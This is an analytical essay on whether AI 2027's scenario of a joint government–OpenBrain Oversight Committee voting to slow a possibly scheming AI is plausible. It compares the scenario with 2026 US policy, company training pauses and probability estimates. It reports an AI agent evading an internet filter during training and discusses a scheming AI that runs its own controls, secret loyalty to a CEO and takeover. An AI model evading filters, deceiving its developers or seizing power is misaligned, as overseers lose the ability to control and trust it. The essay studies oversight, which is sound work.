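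Trump has already gained formal power over a private company by agreement. In June 2025 he let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel in return for a "golden share", which allows the President to veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. Two months later the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, though it agreed not to take a seat on the board. Nippon Steel had a strong reason to accept because it couldn't complete the purchase without Trump's approval. OpenBrain isn't waiting for any approval in October 2027, but it needs the President to protect it from Congress and its competitors.

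### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act sounds like the tool to use on a company that won't sign. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President make companies accept government orders and fill them first, and direct scarce materials and facilities to national defence. OpenBrain benefits from the law from the beginning, because its contract has the Pentagon's highest priority rating, DX, which is based on the Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders first, which could help OpenBrain get chips.

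The Act doesn't give the President an obvious way to take over a company's management. The original version included a power to seize property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills, which he had done to prevent a strike. So the President could probably order OpenBrain to do the Pentagon's work first, but ordering it to stop using its AI for its own research would be much harder to defend in court.

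In AI 2027, the President uses the Act only after the vote to slow down. In November 2027, the President invokes it to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. According to a footnote, this works because the rivals' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, they accept token payments, and they get a place in OpenBrain's new management. In an earlier note, the AI Futures Project says the same plan would be a huge political and legal nightmare if the chief executives resisted. The contract and the Act therefore differ less in the story than in law, since both depend on executives who prefer to cooperate.

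The government tried both kinds of pressure on a real company in early 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract the previous July. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its AI, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to agree. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company refused, which some experts called unprecedented.

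By that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, according to Lawfare. Instead, it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned the government from using its products. In August, a California court struck down one version of the designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. An appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

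When a company refused to change its contract, the government punished it by refusing to buy from it. That wouldn't work well on OpenBrain, because the Pentagon would lose access to the best AI in the world. The case is also discouraging for the people who wrote the memo, because officials pressed a developer to remove restrictions on its AI, and the committee in the story would have to press OpenBrain to add some.

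The appeals court's reasoning is more helpful to them. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the judges accepted that an AI can be a national security risk because it might not do as it is told, even if nobody means any harm. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. On this reasoning, the OpenBrain memo would be ample grounds for removing Agent-4 from the Pentagon's systems. But OpenBrain could still use Agent-4 to design Agent-5, which is what worries the memo's authors.

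### Why would the President turn on OpenBrain?

AI 2027 gives the White House three reasons for tightening its control: the AIs might be misaligned, a private company is gaining power, and there are ordinary worries such as lost jobs. Only the first is a reason to stop using Agent-4. A White House that mainly feared OpenBrain's power would want seats on a committee, and once it had them, it might want Agent-4 to keep working, now partly for the government. So the motives that make the committee likely are poor evidence that it would act on the memo.

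A bigger puzzle in the story is that Kokotajlo has argued that a President in this position would side with the company. In the AI Futures Project's essay on training AGI in secret, he considers what the project's leaders would do if they cared nothing for the public. If they kept the President in the dark and somebody talked, the President might be alarmed enough to shut them down. So they would go to him early, tell him that the technology is dangerous and ask for help keeping it from China. If somebody talked after that, the President's first thought would be "Traitor!"

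A footnote adds that the White House can help the company prevent leaks, and can suppress or discredit any that happen. Probably no other part of the government could stop the project against the President's wishes. He can't judge the company's safety arguments himself, and he will be reluctant to ask outsiders.

OpenBrain has done what these leaders would do by keeping the President informed all year, and the government has helped it guard its secrets. Yet the White House tells the country that OpenBrain had been out of control, when by Kokotajlo's logic it should spend October hunting for the leaker and defending the company.

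The President could call the leaker a traitor and still be furious with OpenBrain's chief executive, because he may have known only part of what leaked. He knew roughly how capable the company's AIs were and was helping to keep that secret. But in August OpenBrain had told him that its systems were fully obedient, and he may have first learned from the newspaper that the company's own researchers disagreed.

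A wish to avoid blame probably explains the White House's response better than a wish to suppress the memo, because suppressing a leak is mostly useful before publication. Afterwards, the President has to either defend a company with a net approval of about -40% or criticise it. Announcing that OpenBrain was out of control and that he has fixed it lets him respond without saying whether the memo is right. It also makes the memo look out of date, which is quite a good way to discredit it.

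The essay also fits the Race ending much better than the Slowdown ending. In the Race ending, the people in charge trust a misaligned AI, which is the result Kokotajlo fears. The committee gives the President more control over the company and leaves the project alone. In the Slowdown ending, officials reject most of the case for continuing, even though the question is highly technical, and OpenBrain then quickly clears several dozen outside experts to work on it. Kokotajlo's argument gives good reasons to doubt both steps.

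Both endings still conflict with the essay on a smaller point. Nobody in the government attacks the memo or its source, and AI 2027 doesn't mention what happens to the whistleblower. If the essay is right, the first week after the article would mostly be spent trying to find the leaker.

### What the White House did in 2026

The President had opposed restrictions on AI well before December 2026. Axios reported in September that he had rejected guardrails on the grounds that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart President. He preferred what he called "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

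The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it independently, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the team and the auditor. The accord says only that it may make sense to put these steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not binding in any other way.

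On 3 December officials met the signatories of the AI accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed. The companies will form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim to" have the directors' committee meet.

Other parts of the government have become involved as well:

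| Measure in 2026 | Who decides | Power over an AI that a company uses only internally |
|---|---|---|
| Review of new models before release (June) | Officials, if the company volunteers | None |
| White House Accord (September) | The company's own directors | The directors can demand fixes, but officials have no vote |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation (by the autumn) | The commission | It can demand documents and testimony, and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
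| Super Intelligence Force (October) | Four senior officials | None. It coordinates policy and writes a report |
| Justice Department task force (November) | Prosecutors | It targets fraud and foreign interference |

The Super Intelligence Force has less authority than its name suggests. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and the other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that no statute gives it any powers. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due 120 days after the announcement, around the beginning of February 2027. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security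 standards. That would be close to the opposite of the story, where the government uses the committee to take on more responsibility.

The Justice Department's group is even further from the memo's concerns about an AI deceiving its own developer. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the group's purpose is to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters.

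The directors' committee is the nearest thing to the story's Oversight Committee. It would read the auditors' reports and could insist that the company fix problems. If OpenBrain had signed the Accord, its alignment researchers could have taken the memo to the internal team or the outside auditor, and either could have raised it with directors who weren't running the company. The argument in the story might then have started a few weeks earlier. But this could also have made the Oversight Committee less likely, since a President who wanted to calm things down could have said that an independent audit was already under way.

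The administration's public measures may understate its influence, because some of what it does is private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that officials met the largest AI companies at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about the rules for their newest models, and kept those rules private. A quiet arrangement between the White House and one company, like the one in the story, would be consistent with this.

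The speed is harder to believe. In the story, the government has about a month between the article and Agent-5 to write an amendment, choose members, hear the evidence and vote. In reality, the Accord came 75 days after the Hugging Face attack became public on 16 July 2026, and the companies took another 65 days to agree on dates. The government in the story would start with large advantages, because 50 officials are already in the silo, the White House has just had a year of unpleasant surprises, and the contract exists. A frightened government could do it in a month, but the real one hasn't behaved as if it were frightened.

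### Why the vote could go either way

AI 2027 doesn't name the committee's ten members or give their individual votes. Suppose five are company executives and five are officials, and four of the executives still want to keep using Agent-4, as they did in September. The committee would then vote 6-4 to continue if three of the officials wanted to slow down, and 6-4 to slow down if all five did.

The officials all work for the President, however, and he could make them vote together. If they all voted to slow down, they would need only one executive to join them to win 6-4. If they all voted to continue, they would win 9-1. A 6-4 vote to continue therefore suggests that the President let his officials make up their own minds, or that the executives are less united than in this example. In reality, the President might well decide alone, with a formal vote afterwards.

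Reasonable members could also disagree about how likely Agent-4 is to be scheming and how bad a takeover or a Chinese lead would be. In a simplified case, Agent-4 will take over if it is scheming and keeps running, slowing down prevents this, and slowing down certainly gives China the lead. A member should then vote to slow down if a Chinese lead would be less bad than the probability of scheming times the badness of a takeover.

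An official who thinks that a Chinese lead would be half as bad as an AI takeover could vote either way without changing her values, depending on how she interprets the two main warning signs. If she believes they are independent, she might put the chance of scheming at 63% and vote to slow down. If she believes they have a common cause, she might put it at 31% and vote to continue. Nobody on the committee can tell her which number is right, because the safety team is still asking for time to run the tests that would settle it.

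The assumption that slowing down certainly loses the lead is too strong. If the chance is only 50%, the expected harm from slowing is half as large, and the same official votes to slow down even at 31%. The opponents of a slowdown mention only sabotage and a treaty as ways to keep the lead. Someone on the committee should have raised a third option, which the White House had drawn up in August: giving OpenBrain the other American companies' datacentres. The White House does this after the vote to slow down. OpenBrain does lose its lead for a while, and by December its AIs and DeepCent's are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power.

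The two options also differ less than they seem to, because the vote to slow down leaves Agent-4 running at first and the chief executive's compromise adds some safeguards. A nervous, undecided committee member could see either as moderate, and would probably pick whichever the President seemed to prefer.

### What companies did with troubling evidence in 2026

In reality a company may slow down without a committee. OpenAI did so several times in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules, and it stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

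OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It paused training, testing and all tool use for its most capable models, and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. The pause was temporary, and by the time Zvi wrote *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and brought in what he calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" from outside.

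Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence that a leading company might stop while it was ahead. The decision of 7 August is the most relevant, because OpenAI acted on a possible danger it couldn't rule out, whereas OpenBrain's leaders carried on because nobody could prove the danger. But OpenAI was worried about what Astra could do, and a company can deal with a dangerous ability by limiting who uses the AI. The memo is about what Agent-4 wants, and extra controls would be much less reassuring in that case because Agent-4 runs some of them.

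Most of the other pauses followed something an AI had already done outside its test environment. They were partial and lasted weeks, and at least two leading companies were slowing down at about the same time. A pause is easier when a rival is pausing too, but American companies may not be free to coordinate pauses. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued them for allegedly agreeing to pace their work.

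OpenBrain's main competitor is Chinese, and real companies have become more candid about how competition affects their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing down, and the new version no longer requires a pause if Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenBrain's leadership makes the same argument in September 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind. The whole company could easily split over whether two months is a significant lead. At OpenBrain's pace, it amounts to eight years of algorithmic progress, but a rival could also close the gap during one careful investigation.

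A committee could overcome this problem in a way that a company can't, because the people who vote to slow down could also act to limit what competitors gain from the pause. The President can at least try to negotiate with Beijing or take other companies' datacentres, which a chief executive can't do.

### Would such a committee be a good thing?

In the Slowdown ending, the committee that stops Agent-4 also gains extraordinary power. It controls the Spec and changes it so that the committee's formal orders override those of any individual leader. Its AIs soon outperform humans at everything. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project compares the members to the "Conditioners" in C.S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, the last generation of humans to choose what everyone after them will be like.

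The team doesn't recommend this. AI Futures Project's October 2025 essay *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls the extreme concentration of power in the committee "a less-than-desirable component" of the ending. In the essay's version of the story, OpenBrain's chief executive makes the AIs secretly loyal to him in August 2027. The government still sets up an Oversight Committee, but its members only think they are in charge. Agent-4 talks the ambitious ones out of grabbing more power, and its successor passes every test that suspicious rivals demand.

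This version doesn't need a leak. The President creates the committee by executive order after an adviser tells him that private companies shouldn't control superhuman hackers any more than nuclear weapons. An executive order can direct federal officials, but it can't by itself give them seats in a private company, so the contract in AI 2027 is the more believable mechanism. The essay also suggests that its authors expect some form of joint control whether or not anybody sees a memo.

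The essay puts the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at 2 to 20%, assuming that humans keep control of AI. The range reflects different guesses within the team. The team also thinks this is less likely if solving alignment takes a government-run slowdown, because officials would be watching what happened inside the company. The committee could therefore keep one person from taking all the power while still concentrating it in ten people.

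A committee of ten people with clearances can hear secret evidence and decide within days, which Congress can't. But none of them represents the legislature, the courts or the rest of the world, and half may work for a company that would lose money or status if the memo is right.

### How likely are the committee and a slowdown?

If the article came out, the public was angry and Congress was demanding answers, the White House would almost certainly respond in some visible way within a month (perhaps 95% likely). The response would most likely be an investigation, an outside audit or a new set of voluntary commitments.

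A joint committee in which officials can vote on which AIs OpenBrain uses internally is much less likely. A reasonable estimate is 20% within the month that matters and 30% by the end of 2027. The best reasons for a higher estimate are the golden share in US Steel and the existing contract, and the best reason for a lower one is the President's preference for self-policing. If the administration wanted formal control, amending the contract would be the easiest way to get it, because OpenBrain would have strong reasons to sign.

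If the committee existed in time, it would have about a 40% chance of voting for real restrictions on Agent-4. The executives have already rejected the case once and the evidence hasn't improved, but officials who had just told the country they were fixing the problem would find it awkward to do nothing. Without a committee, OpenBrain might still restrict Agent-4 under public pressure or after a private call from the President. The pauses of 2026 make this reasonably plausible, with a chance of about 25%.

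Together, these estimates give about a 28% chance that the leak leads to a real slowdown before Agent-5 is finished. About 20 of those 28 percentage points come from cases with no committee. All of these estimates would be higher if the memo personally frightened the President, who might not need anyone else's vote to act.
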